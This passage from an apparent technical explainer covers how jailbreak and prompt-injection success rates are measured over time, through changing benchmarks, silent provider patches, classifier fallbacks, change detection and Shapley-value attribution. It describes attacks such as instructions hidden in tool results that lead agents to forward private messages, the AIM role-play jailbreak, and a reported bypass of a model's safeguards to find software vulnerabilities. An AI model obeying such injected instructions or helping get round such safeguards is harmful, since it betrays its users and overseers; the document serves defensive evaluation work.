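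Two attacks can draw the same number of responses from the target but require different amounts of effort. On Llama 3.1 8B, one attack reached a 60% success rate with a single response per goal, but it had called its attacker model about 17 times per goal to prepare. Another needed 13 responses but only about 7 attacker calls. He and colleagues report attacker calls separately for this reason. Effort is even harder to count for attacks that learn in advance. Zhou and colleagues list one that used 8 model calls per test case during the evaluation, after 60,000 calls to build its strategy library. A table that shows only the 8 calls makes the attack's budget look very small, and a second test that reuses the library wouldn't need the 60,000 calls again.

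### Prompt-injection results from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5

AI companies publish safety results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Readers can compare results across several cards to see changes over time, but the tests change too. Anthropic, for example, replaced its main external benchmark for prompt injection between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 5.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 defines a prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in the results of tools that an AI agent uses during a task, such as text in an email the agent is summarizing. The user is the victim, and the attacker wants the agent to do something like forward private messages, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and wants an answer that the model should refuse. A program can often check whether the agent took the action, so judge error may matter less for prompt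 injections. A prompt-injection rate therefore can't replace a jailbreak rate, but a change in the attack library or the number of attempts affects both in the same way.

The older benchmark, Agent Red Teaming (ART), came from the security company Gray Swan. Thousands of people had refined attacks against the models available at the time, and Gray Swan selected attacks that worked on several of them. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, an attacker broke through Opus 4.5's safeguards 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. (VentureBeat gives the same three figures for coding tests, which is probably a mistake, since ART covers tool use.)

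Anthropic still reported ART results for Opus 4.8. By the time of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic's recent models resisted almost all of the benchmark's attacks and differed little from one another. Anthropic reported ART results once more, on 19 scenarios, alongside a replacement built with Gray Swan, government institutes and other developers. The new benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and covers coding and computer use as well as other tools. Anthropic stopped reporting ART results with Opus 5, in July 2026.

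| Model | Benchmark | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 | ART | 4.7% | – | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | Replacement | 0.5% | 5.5% | – |
| Opus 5 | Replacement | 0.2% | 2.0% | – |

The headline figures for the oldest and newest models, 63% and 2%, come from different scenarios, attacks and numbers of attempts, so their ratio doesn't show that prompt injection has become about thirty times harder. The any-of-K formula can't convert one number of attempts into another here either, because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. A constant 4.7% chance of success per attempt would give 99% after 100 attempts, well above the measured 63%.

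The figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 can be compared because Anthropic used the same attacks, scenarios and attempt counts for both, and switched off additional safeguards. The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% is therefore evidence that Opus 5 is harder to attack with this library. On the same benchmark, the rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were almost equal, at 20.8% and 20.0% with 15 attempts. These two rates are for the services rather than the models alone, because Anthropic tested them through public interfaces that may include extra safeguards.

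The new benchmark uses attacks developed against particular models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and attacks tend to work best on the models they were written for. Anthropic therefore warns that the results for those two models are not directly comparable with the rest. For the same reason, any new model can look more robust than it is when tested with a library built against its predecessors.

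Anthropic also uses attackers that improve through practice on the test scenarios. For these tests, the Opus 5 card gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. With extended thinking (a mode in which the model reasons before it acts) and no added safeguards, the results were:

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
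| Coding | 200 | 7.03% of attempts, 23 of 40 scenarios | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14% of attempts, 7 of 14 scenarios | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Browser use | 10 | 31.5% of attempts, 81 of 129 scenarios | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios |

In the coding test, the success rate per attempt fell by a factor of more than twelve, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell by less than half. The second measure would matter more to a persistent attacker.

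The number of broken scenarios can also change by chance, even with 200 attempts per scenario. When Anthropic added a safeguard to Claude Mythos 5 in the coding test, the attack success rate fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The successes fell only from about 36 to about 33 out of 8,000 attempts, but were spread over more scenarios. In the computer-use test, a safeguard seemed to raise the attack success rate against Opus 5 without thinking from 0.39% to 0.43%. Anthropic points out that this is one extra success in 2,800 attempts and indistinguishable from noise.

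Anthropic's browser results for Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 are not directly comparable because the test set-up changed. When Anthropic launched a version of its browser extension with Opus 4.5 and improved protections, it tested the product using an internal attacker with 100 attempts per environment. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* gives a success rate of 1% for what appears to be this test. The 3.70% rate for Opus 5 is for the model with its safeguards removed, on a different set of environments and with ten attempts. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded.

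In a test closer to jailbreaking, Anthropic gives its coding agent 61 malicious user requests, ten times each, and reports how often the agent refuses. The Sonnet 5 card reported a refusal rate of 95.24% for Opus 4.8, but the Opus 5 card reported 89.42% for the same model. Anthropic attributes such differences to updates to the evaluation. Sonnet 5's rate was 92.37% in both cards, so Opus 4.8 appeared safer than Sonnet 5 in the first card and less safe in the second. Opus 5 scored 89.00%, which is about six points below the old figure for Opus 4.8 but almost the same as the restated one.

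### Freezing the library or updating it

If the library is frozen, a change in the score can't come from new attacks. But fixed prompts become less effective as providers patch the weaknesses they exploit, and a developer can train a model on published attacks or similar ones. The score then falls even if a new attacker would do as well as before. Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security. It can keep test material out of training, as it says it does with the 129 browser environments, but outsiders can't easily check this, and even secret attacks become outdated.

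An updated library gives a better estimate of what a capable attacker could do today. A company deciding whether to release a model needs that estimate more than it needs results that are comparable over time. But each update breaks the comparison with earlier results, which can hide a change in the model's safety in either direction. If a model has become safer while the library has become stronger, the ASR may stay the same. Learning attackers have the same problem, because their strength depends on the attacker model, what they have already learned and luck during the search.

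Testing old and new models together avoids part of the dilemma. In a one-week contest for Sonnet 5, Anthropic and Gray Swan invited experts to attack several anonymized models. Attacks on Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.19% of the time, compared with 1.41% for Sonnet 4.6. The gap between the models is informative because they all faced the same group of attackers and the same 11 scenarios. The 0.19% is of little use for comparison across contests, since the next one will have different attackers and perhaps different scenarios. This approach works only while the older models are still available to test.

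A team that wants to compare scores over a long period can also run both the old and new libraries on the same model when it switches, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 5. This shows how much the score changes when only the library differs. It is most useful if the team switches early, because once almost every attack in the old library fails, the comparison can't show what a given score on the old benchmark would have been on the new one. Anthropic's models had nearly saturated ART by the time its replacement arrived.

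## Provider patches and silent changes in live services

A team testing a commercial service can keep its strategy library, judge and attempt budget fixed, but not the target. The provider can change the service at any time, often without an announcement, and keep the same model name.

### What can change behind one name

A provider can change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The provider may train the model further to refuse newly discovered attacks, or replace it with a smaller model trained to imitate the original. It can also store each weight with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run but slightly changes its logits. Moving the model to different chips or software also slightly changes its logits.

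A live service can also change while its model stays the same. On three occasions in 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt. According to Chauvin and colleagues, xAI blamed rogue employees for two of these and a bad update for the third.

Providers can also misroute requests. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025, including routing errors, that went unnoticed for weeks although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. Suppose an attack normally succeeds on 40% of goals, but on 60% when requests hit the fault. With 16% of requests affected, the ASR would rise only to 43%, a difference that a test with 50 goals would almost never detect.

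Many services also have safety classifiers, smaller models that check requests and responses and block some of them. Anthropic uses them on Fable 5 alongside access controls, safety training and offline monitoring, and warns that the classifiers may change over time. It can also adjust their "safety margin", the band of probably harmless requests that they block as a precaution. A provider can also suspend the tester's account.

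A snapshot is a promise about one version of the model, so it covers the weights more clearly than anything around them:

| What the provider changes | Possible effect on a jailbreak test | Does a dated snapshot rule it out? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The model refuses more or less often | Yes, if the provider keeps its promise |
| Numerical precision, chips, software | Verdicts flip on borderline goals | Not necessarily |
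| System prompt | The model refuses more or less often | Not where the provider writes the prompt, as in a chat app |
| Input and output classifiers | Requests stop getting through, or start to | Not necessarily |
| Routing | A different model answers | Not necessarily |
| Action against the account | The run ends early | No |

### Two early comparisons

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. They sent 100 sensitive questions to each version, first plainly and then inside AIM, a well-known jailbreak prompt that asks the model to play an amoral chatbot. They set the temperature to 0.1 and labelled the responses by hand. The share of questions that each version answered directly was:

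| Model | Plain, March | Plain, June | AIM, March | AIM, June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 21% | 5% | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 8% | 100% | 96% |

Chance can't explain the fall from 78% to 31%. With 100 questions and one response each, the difference between the two rates has a standard deviation of at most about 6 points, and the fall was 47 points. The four-point fall for GPT-3.5 could easily be due to chance.

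Chen and colleagues thought it likely that OpenAI had given GPT-4 a stronger safety layer in June, but they couldn't tell from outside whether it was part of the model or a filter around it. In their other tests, GPT-4 had also become much worse at following instructions in general, which suggests another explanation. When they asked it to put a yes-or-no answer in square brackets, it complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, mostly because it changed the capitalization. AIM works by giving the model a role to play, so a model that follows instructions less closely may resist AIM without being better at recognising harm.

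AIM was also the most popular prompt on a public jailbreak website, so OpenAI could have trained the June version on it. A test with only that prompt can't show whether the model would have resisted a new one.

OpenAI had published both versions with dates, so this was not a secret patch. A developer who requested the March version by its full name could have kept using it. Developers who used the undated name faced a greater risk, because OpenAI could point that name to a new version.

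In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks on 160 forbidden questions, using attacks that need no access to a model's internals. On 16 February 2024, most of the attacks on GPT-3.5 became less effective. The researchers explain in a footnote that the name "GPT-3.5" pointed to version 0613 until that date and to version 0125 afterwards.

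The date of the switch makes the new version the obvious cause. Success rates fell most for fixed prompts written by people and for most attacks that disguise the request, for example by encoding it. They stayed fairly stable for three attacks that generate new prompts as they run. This pattern would be expected if the new version had been trained to resist familiar prompts, although Chu and colleagues couldn't see what OpenAI had changed.

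They also saw small fluctuations after the switch, and minor declines for two attacks on GPT-4, whose version had not changed. They suspected unannounced updates. The evidence for this is weak, because in their main results those two attacks succeeded on GPT-4 about 50% of the time, give or take 5 points, so small declines could be ordinary variation between runs.

Their judge was also GPT-4, so if OpenAI did quietly update the model, the update may have changed both GPT-4's responses and the judge's verdicts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some of the attacks also called ChatGPT to write or assess their prompts, so a silent change at OpenAI could have affected the target, the attacker and the judge at once.

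### One token an hour

Repeating a jailbreak test every two weeks is slow and expensive. Chauvin and colleagues developed a much cheaper check that sends no harmful requests. It uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens, which some services return along with the text. These fluctuate between identical requests, so the check has to decide whether a difference is larger than the usual noise. It works as follows:

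1. Send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, together with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Repeat this N times.
2. Do the same later, again N times.
3. If a token is missing from one of the lists, give it the lowest log probability on that list, since its true value can't be higher.
4. Average each token's log probability within each of the two groups. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences over all tokens. Call the result S.
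5. Pool all 2N responses, split them at random into two new groups of N, and calculate S again. Repeat this many times.
6. The p-value is the share of random splits in which S is at least as large as in the real data.

This is a permutation test. If nothing has changed, the labels "earlier" and "later" are arbitrary, so shuffling them should often produce an S as large as the observed one.

For example, suppose one token's log probability is −1.00, −1.02 and −0.98 in the morning, and −1.10, −1.12 and −1.08 in the evening. The averages differ by 0.10. There are 20 ways to split six values into two groups of three, and only the real split and the same split with the labels swapped give a difference that large. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 10%, even though the groups don't overlap. With ten responses in each group there are 184,756 splits, and two groups that don't overlap would give a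 p-value of about 1 in 92,000.

Chauvin and colleagues first tried the one-token test on 290 altered copies of five small open models, using ten responses from each version. They had trained some copies slightly further, and had deleted some of the weights or added noise to them in others. The test's area under the ROC curve was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test that asked 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for one that compared the text of responses. The confidence intervals of the first two overlap, so the one-token test's clearest advantage over the algebra test is its price. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with the one-token test and $332 with the algebra questions.

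They then monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers, hourly, over more than four months. An endpoint here is one model as served by one provider. Since nobody could tell them when a change had really happened, they used a stricter rule than the p-value. They compared each set of 24 hourly responses with the next, and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes:

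| Provider | Changes per year | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Years of tracking, all endpoints together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 71 | 13.0 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0.0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0.0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
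| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All | 0.86 | 37 | 189 | 42.8 |

If a service changes at random, at the average rate of 0.86 times a year, the chance of at least one change between the fictional team's March and September tests is about 35%. At Fireworks' rate, it is about 67%. The rates for individual providers are rough because most are based on only a handful of changes. Finding no changes at OpenAI is encouraging, but its true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 a year. Two of the 37 changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so the number of separate events is slightly lower.

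The strict rule probably missed many smaller changes, because S has to exceed 1.0 on average across all the tokens, and a shift of 1.0 in a log probability multiplies or divides the probability by about 2.7.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Published weights don't change, so these providers had presumably changed how they served the model or substituted a different version. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius would not give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

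The test detects that something has changed, but not what. In one case on Chutes, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which probably reflects a superficial change in how the service converts tokens to text. The response to "x" also doesn't show whether the model has become easier to jailbreak. The test could flag both a patch that makes the model refuse more and a cheaper, compressed copy that refuses less.

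A more serious weakness for jailbreak testing is that the test may miss changes to a provider's filters. Chauvin and colleagues argue that the vast majority of realistic changes affect the first token of output. That is reasonable for changes to the model, but a classifier that blocks requests about malware should not react to the letter "x". The hourly log probabilities could therefore stay the same even if the provider completely rebuilt its filters.

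Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities. Their follow-up method needs only the output text. At a very low temperature, a model nearly always gives the same first token unless two tokens are almost equally likely. Even a tiny change to the model can then change which one it gives. The method sends many random inputs three times each, keeps those whose first token varies, and later checks whether the mix of tokens has changed. Chauvin and colleagues tried it on 131 endpoints and found such inputs for most of them. It would probably work less well on services that don't let users lower the temperature, such as those for Anthropic's newer models.

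### Attacks change while a filter stays the same

A service can also become easier to attack if its provider does not update its defences. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 ordinary requests dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's data and left it unchanged. At a setting that wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary requests, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% at the start to 5.5% in the last month.

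The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size depends on assumptions about which prompts people used. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from only 76 prompts on the website that had listed AIM. Piet and colleagues simulated the daily use of these prompts from users' votes, assuming that half the attackers choose popular prompts and half choose those that are gaining votes. The last month's figure also comes from a single training run. Across ten runs with different seeds, the fixed detector averaged 95.8% over the whole period, plus or minus 2 points.

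When Piet and colleagues retrained the detector every week on its own classifications, it caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks in the last month. A provider that adopted this method would change its filter slightly each week, so testers would have no single patch date to look for. Retraining was much less effective against unfamiliar kinds of attack, and the detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that drew harmful responses in two automated attacks absent from the data.

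A team that tests with whatever attacks are circulating may therefore see the ASR rise against an unchanged service.

### Two patches to Fable 5

Providers rarely say when they have patched a service against a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is an exception. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to it after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. It restored access on 1 July with a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

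Few people could have measured the effect of this patch. The public had access to the original safeguards for three days, and outsiders could not test them after Anthropic replaced them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both versions, and Anthropic says the center agrees they are "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic also reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior, in thousands of hours of red teaming before the launch. Neither statement gives a success rate that could be used to compare the two versions.

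An outsider who had stored attack prompts and responses between 9 and 12 June could have replayed the prompts in July. Comparing the responses would have shown whether the service as a whole had changed, but not whether only the classifier had changed. Someone who knew the technique could have checked the 99% figure, but would have needed about 300 attempts, all blocked, to rule out a pass rate above 1% with 95% confidence.

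It also matters what the tester counts. When the classifier blocks a request, the service notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The success rate for the service is then

share answered by Fable × success rate on Fable + share sent to Opus × success rate on Opus

Suppose that before a patch, Fable answers 80% of the attack prompts and the attack succeeds on 10% of those, while Opus answers the other 20% and the attack succeeds on 5%. The overall rate is 8% plus 1%, or 9%. If the patch sends half of the prompts to Opus and changes nothing else, the overall rate falls to 7.5%. A tester who counts only successes on Fable, as a share of all prompts, would also be correct to report a fall from 8% to 5%, as would one who looks only at the prompts Fable answered and reports 10% both times.

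For the technique in the Amazon report, the difference could be large. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities Fable 5 had and write the same demonstration exploit for one of them. A blocked request might therefore still get a useful answer from Opus. A judge that saw only the final text could count that answer as a success, even though the classifier had worked as intended.

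Franco's tests of Anthropic models show how much the share of prompts answered can affect the attack success rate. In the tree-search attack, Opus 4.8 responded to 91.0% of attempts and Fable 5 to 56.1%. Their overall success rates were 8.5% and 5.0%, but their rates among answered prompts were almost equal, at 10.1% and 9.7%. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* compares different models rather than one model before and after a patch, but outsiders could keep the same two counts for a patched service. A fall in the share answered would suggest that the provider had tightened a filter, although a model that had learned to refuse with an empty response could cause the same fall.

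The next documented patch made the safeguards less strict. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, announced a retrained biology classifier that sends about 85% fewer biology-related requests to another model. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and wanted to stop blocking harmless ones, such as questions about lab results. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests.

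If a test set contains borderline biology questions, its ASR could rise after this patch even if protection against dangerous requests is as strong as before. The fallback model for biology was now Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, so prompts that the classifier still blocked could also get different answers. The name "Fable 5" did not change.

Outsiders can count blocked requests only if the service identifies them. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that detected requests aimed at developing advanced language models and made its responses less effective without telling the user. Willison (2026) reported on 11 June, in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, that Anthropic had agreed to make this safeguard visible after a public outcry. With a hidden safeguard like this, a tester could not tell a deliberately weakened response from a poor one, and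 a judge might score both as failed attacks.

### Suspended accounts

Jailbreak tests send large numbers of harmful requests, which can look like abuse to a provider. Schwinn and colleagues found that harmful queries to proprietary services frequently led to account suspensions. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, they cite these suspensions and providers' unannounced updates as reasons for testing only open models. They add that interrupted runs can introduce selection bias, because the goals a tester completed may differ from those left unfinished.

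Suppose a list of 50 goals starts with 30 mild ones, on which the attack succeeds half the time, and ends with 20 severe ones, on which it succeeds 10% of the time. A complete run should succeed on 17 goals, or 34%. If the provider suspends the account after the thirtieth goal, the expected ASR is 50% when the tester counts only the attempted goals and 30% when the tester counts the missing goals as failures, and a reader can't tell from either figure that the run stopped early.

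Randomizing the order of the goals prevents this bias, but not every bias. Providers may suspend accounts because of what the attacks ask for or obtain, so an attack that is flagged more often may have more of its run cut off than a subtler one. A tester who continues from a new account may not get quite the same service, because access controls and offline monitoring can differ between accounts.

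Avoiding live services can also limit how widely a study's results apply. The largest human audit of jailbreak judges covers only models that ran without a provider's filters, routing or account monitoring, so the judge error rates it reports may not apply to the services most people use.

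## Finding which cause moved a score

The fictional team's ASR fell from 40% in March to 28% in September. Suppose the team learns that three things changed in between: the provider patched the target, the maintainers of the red-team tool updated its strategy library, and a colleague switched to a stricter judge. The two totals can't show how much each change contributed to the 12-point fall. To measure that, the team needs scores for combinations it never ran, such as the new target with the old library and the old judge.

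### One change at a time

Suppose that both versions of everything are still available. The team goes back to the March set-up and replaces one part at a time. For now, treat these made-up scores as long-run averages with no random noise:

| Target | Library | Judge | ASR | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | Old | Old | 40% | – |
| New | Old | Old | 22% | −18 |
| New | New | Old | 34% | +12 |
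| New | New | New | 28% | −6 |

On this reading, the patch removed 18 points, the new library added 12 and the new judge removed 6. Banks use the same procedure to explain changes in their loss forecasts. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) calls it walk analysis and shows that the steps add up to the total change whatever order the inputs are changed in. So the team's split could be wrong even though its three figures sum to −12.

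The team then tests the old target with the new library and the old judge, and gets 46%. If it replaces the library first, the library adds 6 points (40% to 46%) and the patch then removes 12 (46% to 34%). The patch's effect is a third smaller than in the original order and the library's is half as large, although none of the earlier scores has changed.

The split changes because the patch and the library affect some of the same goals. Suppose the old library succeeded on 20 of the 50 goals in March, and the patch stopped it on nine of them, leaving 11. On the old target, the new library succeeds on the same 20 goals and three others. On the new target, it succeeds on the 11, the three others and three of the nine where the patch stopped the old library, for a total of 17, or 34%.

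The attribution depends on the order of the changes because of the three reopened goals, on which the attack fails only when the old library is used against the new target. If the team changes the target first, it attributes the loss of these three successes to the patch and their recovery to the library. If it changes the library first, all three count as successes throughout.

Statisticians call this an interaction, and its size here is

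34 − 22 − 46 + 40 = +6 points

Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, compares an interaction to instant coffee, which needs both powder and water, so giving either one all the credit is arbitrary. Naszodi prefers to report the interaction separately. With March as the starting point, that gives −18 for the patch, +6 for the library and +6 for the interaction. Working backwards from the new target and new library gives −12, +12 and −6 instead.

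Including the interaction in an effect can reverse the effect's sign. Naszodi studied why the share of couples with equal education changed in five countries. For Romania between 1977 and 1992, the estimated effect of changing preferences was negative on its own but positive once it included the interaction.

Interactions also appear in tests that use language models. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), the choice of judge accounts for 8.7% of the variation in judges' scores, the way of prompting it for 1.2%, and the interaction between the two for 5.6%. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a coding experiment that crossed models with harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. In six of nine comparisons, changing the harness reversed the order of two models. An example from jailbreak tests is the translation attack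 that scored 96.0% under one of Nguyen and colleagues' judges and 2.7% under another. Adding that attack to a library could raise the ASR a lot or hardly at all, depending on the judge.

Averages can hide an interaction between causes. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), a study of AI grading, found that the interaction between grading method and harness explained 0.0% of the variance in average scores, even though individual verdicts clearly depended on the combination. The fictional team should therefore compare the verdicts on each goal as well as the totals.

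### Averaging over the orders

Three changes with two versions each make eight combinations: the March set-up, the September set-up and six hybrids. The team has scores for three of the hybrids. The other three differ from combinations it has already run only in the judge, so it can fill them by giving the stored responses to the new judge:

| Target | Library | Old judge | New judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
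| Old | Old | 40% | 28% |
| New | Old | 22% | 20% |
| Old | New | 46% | 36% |
| New | New | 34% | 28% |

The new judge alone lowers the March score from 40% to 28%, which is the September figure. Under the new judge, the patch removes 8 points and the new library adds 8, so their effects cancel. A team that checked the judge first, because re-scoring takes little compute, might stop there and wrongly conclude that the target hadn't changed.

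The six possible orders give these contributions:

| Order of replacement | Patch | Library | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target, library, judge | −18 | +12 | −6 |
| Library, target, judge | −12 | +6 | −6 |
| Target, judge, library | −18 | +8 | −2 |
| Library, judge, target | −8 | +6 | −10 |
| Judge, target, library | −8 | +8 | −12 |
| Judge, library, target | −8 | +8 | −12 |
| Average | −12 | +8 | −8 |

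The averages in the last row are Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's gains among its members. *Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) uses them to explain changes in data. It lists four conditions that only Shapley values meet in full: the shares add up to the total, causes that always contribute equally get equal shares, a cause that never contributes gets zero, and when two totals are added together, each cause's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

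These are conditions for a fair division, and meeting them doesn't make the result a measurement. The judge's Shapley value is −8, but no two scores that differ only in the judge are 8 points apart. *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) notes that theory gives no reason to prefer one order of replacement to another, and describes averaging over the orders as a heuristic. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) points out that with only two causes, the Shapley value is the midpoint of the answers from the two orders. Agreeing on this convention is useful if a team needs one figure per cause in every report.

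For a specific question, the table usually has a better answer. If the team wants to know whether the patch works against the attacks it used in March, the relevant figure is the 18-point drop under the old judge. The patch's effect against the September library, as measured by the September judge, is a drop of 8 points. The firmest general finding is that the patch lowered the ASR in every order, by 8 to 18 points.

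The split also depends on what counts as one cause. Mei and Lin warn that grouping several changes can hide interactions within the group, while testing them separately makes the number of runs grow quickly. Five changes would need 30 hybrids. Mei and Lin advise choosing the groups before looking at the results, and combining changes that can't occur separately. A provider's patch often has to be treated as one group, because an outsider can't run the new weights behind the old filter.

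The analyst also needs information beyond the scores to know what changed. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which two different changes in the data produce exactly the same fall in a model's performance, so its method requires the analyst to supply a diagram of what causes what. Similarly, the fictional team needs to know that only the target, library and judge changed between its eight scores. If the script also began sending a different temperature in September, the team would use the table to attribute the temperature's effect to one of the other three.

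### What the team can recover later

In practice, the team will probably start asking questions after the provider has retired the old model. What it can still find out depends on what it saved:

| Target | Library | How to get the score after the old target is gone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old | Old | Re-score the March responses |
| New | Old | Run the saved March library, or replay the March prompts |
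| Old | New | Impossible |
| New | New | Re-score the September responses |

Either judge can score any stored response, so the team can still fill six of the eight cells. The two that are lost are the 46% and the 36%. Without them, it can't identify the following effects:

| Effect | Old judge | New judge | Still identifiable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch, against the old library | −18 | −8 | Yes |
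| New library, on the new target | +12 | +8 | Yes |
| Patch, against the new library | −12 | −8 | No |
| New library, on the old target | +6 | +8 | No |
| Interaction of patch and library | +6 | 0 | No |

The team also loses one of its four measurements of the judge's effect (the fall from 46% to 36%) and all three Shapley values, which need every cell. It can still measure the total change and the combined effect of the patch and library under each judge.

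If the team fills the gap by assuming there is no interaction, it can't tell which estimate to trust. Under the old judge, the new library adds 12 points on the new target, so the estimate for the missing score is 40% plus 12 points, or 52%, but the true figure is 46%. Under the new judge, the same assumption gives 28% plus 8 points, or 36%, which is correct.

It can sometimes set a limit instead. If the new library contains every old strategy, and the tool still tries each one as many times, the new library should do at least as well as the old one on the old target. The missing score under the old judge is then at least 40%, so the patch removed at least 6 points against the new library.

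A judge can also become unavailable. Gibert, Despujols and Rochet (2026), in *Better Deck or Different Judge?*, used language models to grade 17 banking presentations through several rounds of development. One round averaged 86.8 points out of 100 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet as the judge, but only 73.8 when Sonnet graded the same files five days later. The settings, the judge's access to tools and the version of Sonnet behind the name may all have changed, and the researchers couldn't identify the cause. They had graded another round only with the earlier set-up, so they couldn't compare its score with those from their other main judge. A provider can't retire an open-weight judge that testers run on their own machines.

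Saving the totals, or even every verdict, isn't enough for any of this. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often can't correct an unfair comparison afterwards unless they logged the experiment in great detail. Existing logs were insufficient for their own study, so Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments. The industry group MLCommons keeps much fuller records. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight systems, and MLCommons retains the attack prompts, responses, human annotations and scoring records for authorized reviewers. Someone with those records could re-score every response and, because the models' weights are public, run new attacks on the same models years later.

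### Replayed attacks and fresh ones

The team can score the new target with the old library in two ways. It can replay the exact prompts from March, or it can restart the attacker with the saved March library and let it write new prompts. The two methods will usually give different scores.

An adaptive attacker revises its prompts when the target refuses. The March prompts came from a search against the March model, and nobody has adjusted them to the patched one. Replaying them therefore understates what a real attacker could achieve against the patched model.

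Chu and colleagues give an idea of how large the gap can be. They generated jailbreak prompts against Vicuna, sent them to other models, and separately ran the same attacks on each model directly. Their strongest attack, which searches for a suffix to add to a prompt template, had these success rates:

| Target | Attack run directly | Prompts made for Vicuna |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | 88% | 21% |
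| Llama 3 | 88% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 | 55% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 99% |

The loss was large on the Llama models and negligible on the two OpenAI models. A patched model probably resembles its predecessor more than Llama 2 resembles Vicuna, so the loss from replay may be smaller after a patch. But a patch aimed at the stored prompts could block nearly all of them while small variations still work.

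Replay has another bias if the team sends only the prompts that succeeded, because some of them succeeded by luck. In the earlier example of 100 goals, 80 have a 2% chance of success per attempt and 20 have a 50% chance. If all the randomness comes from the target's responses, replaying only the successful prompts against the same, unchanged target would succeed 43% of the time. Replaying all 100 prompts avoids this, provided the attacker made a fixed number of attempts. If it stopped at its first success, even a full replay will tend to score lower than the original run, because where the stored sequence ended also depended on luck.

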